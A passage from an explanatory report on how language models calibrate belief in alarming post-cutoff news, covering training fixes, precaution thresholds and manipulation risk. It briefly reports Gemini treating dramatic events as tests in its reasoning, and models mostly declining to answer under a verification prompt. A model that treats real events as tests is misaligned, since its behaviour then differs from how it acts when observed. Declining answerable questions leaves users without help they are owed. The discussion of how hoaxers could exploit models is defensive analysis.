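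Calibration learned in ordinary times may also fail in a crisis, when the relationships between events change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

Simulated worlds could provide the missing disasters. A developer could replay a simulated city 1,000 times and reward the model for matching the true frequency of floods, which carries far more information than a single outcome. But the model might learn how often floods happen in the simulation and apply that rate to real cities. Training on many invented catastrophes could also make the model more likely to treat dramatic events as tests, as Gemini has done in its reasoning. The ForecastBench-Sim results don't settle whether such training would help, because Lee and colleagues used the simulated cities only to test models.

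### Teaching a model what its cutoff means

A model that assumes its training text describes the present needs a different correction. It has to learn that people use it months or years after that text ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* shows why this is harder than teaching it a new date. The researchers shifted every year in the post-training examples forwards or backwards by a fixed amount. When asked for the current year, the model then gave the shifted year or one very close to it. But its verb tenses implied the right year for only one of eight target years.

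They also edited the model's parameters directly. Edits that targeted verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight cases, yet the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. No method changed both the implied year and the stated year, so a developer who checks only whether the model can name the year may wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

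Teaching a model the general rule that conversations take place after its training cutoff, and that surprising search results are therefore normal, might work better than teaching it a particular year. Slocum and colleagues found that claims learned from training documents withstood challenges better than claims in instructions, so documents explaining this rule might have a more lasting effect than a line in the system prompt. This is an inference, because their experiments planted false claims and didn't test this rule.

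The model would also need practice judging news from after its cutoff. Real news is hard to use for this, because once the model has trained on an event, reports of that event are no longer unfamiliar. Invented news avoids this problem, but it could train the model to treat everything after its cutoff as fiction, which is the error the training is supposed to remove.

The practice must also include false reports, because a model that sees only true ones could learn to accept any claim dated after its cutoff. The model should learn to accept a well-sourced report, reject one that good sources contradict, and, when it has no way to check, say that it can't tell. Half the reports of each kind should be alarming, or the model may learn to treat alarm as a clue to whether a report is true.

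### Advice that doesn't need a high probability

Some of the harm from an alarm discount can be avoided without changing the model's credence at all, because a precaution can be worthwhile even when a disaster is unlikely. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays on average when

probability of the disaster > C / L

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1/50, or 2%. Suppose a model gives a flood a 5% chance. If 100 households facing that risk each spend 1 on moving their valuables upstairs, they spend 100 in total. About five of them would otherwise have lost 50 each, so the precaution saves about 250. The model can tell a household that a flood is unlikely and still advise moving the valuables.

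This rule makes the advice less sensitive to errors in the probability. An alarm discount that lowers the model's credence from 6% to 3% doesn't change its advice, but one that lowers it from 3% to 1.5% makes the model wrongly advise against the precaution. The rule therefore protects people best when the burden of the precaution is very small compared with the loss, and it can't replace accurate probabilities near the threshold.

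The threshold also rises if the precaution only partly works. A precaution that prevents 40% of the loss of 50 saves 20, so it is worth taking only when the chance is above 5%. If a model gives this advice whenever the chance is 3%, the precaution will be unnecessary 97 times out of 100. People who remember those false alarms may ignore the next warning, an effect that the simple formula leaves out.

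Models can at least sometimes follow this kind of reasoning, as GPT-5-mini did when Yamin and colleagues told it how much worse some medical triage errors are than others.

### Would it make models easier to manipulate?

Raising a model's credence in alarming claims would help people who invent them. A fixed increase would be especially easy to exploit, because a hoaxer could make a story more believable to the model just by making it more frightening. The rule for precautions has a similar weakness. If someone claims that a $1 precaution will prevent a $1 million loss, the threshold falls to 0.0001%, which almost any story will pass. The model therefore has to question the size of the claimed loss as well as the probability of the event.

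Checking sources is a better response than believing or doubting everything more. Suppose a model reads 1,000 alarming claims, of which 200 are true, and starts with the same acceptance rates as the model in the earlier signal-detection example:

| | True claims accepted (of 200) | False claims accepted (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict bar** | 120 | 40 |
| **Lower bar, no checking** | 166 | 137 |
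| **Strict bar, with checking** | 179 | 40 |

Lowering the bar to zero makes the model accept 46 more true claims, but also 97 more false ones. If checking raises discernment, d′, from 1.9 to 2.9, as assumed in the last row, the model accepts 59 more true claims and no more false ones. These figures are invented, and checking might help much less in practice, but moving the bar alone could not produce the result in the last row.

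Checking helps because independent reports provide more evidence than repeated ones. In the first invasion example, an anonymous post raised credence from 0.1% to about 5%. A second post from someone who had separately seen the troops would raise it to about 71%. Ten copies of the first post should leave credence at about 5%. A model that counts pages without checking their sources will treat the ten copies as strong confirmation, so someone spreading a rumour can mislead it by reposting the same claim.

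Telling a model to be careful isn't enough. FutureBench's Verify prompt mostly made models decline to answer, because they had only one unsourced passage and nothing to compare it with. Live search can help more, as it apparently did for Grok 4 on the altered BBC questions. But it isn't a complete defence, because a determined manipulator can publish several pages that appear independent.

Requiring a second source delays belief in early warnings that are true. When a local doctor reports an unusual illness, there may be no second source for days. In the meantime, the model can label the report as unconfirmed, recommend precautions that are easy to take and reverse, and keep looking for independent evidence.
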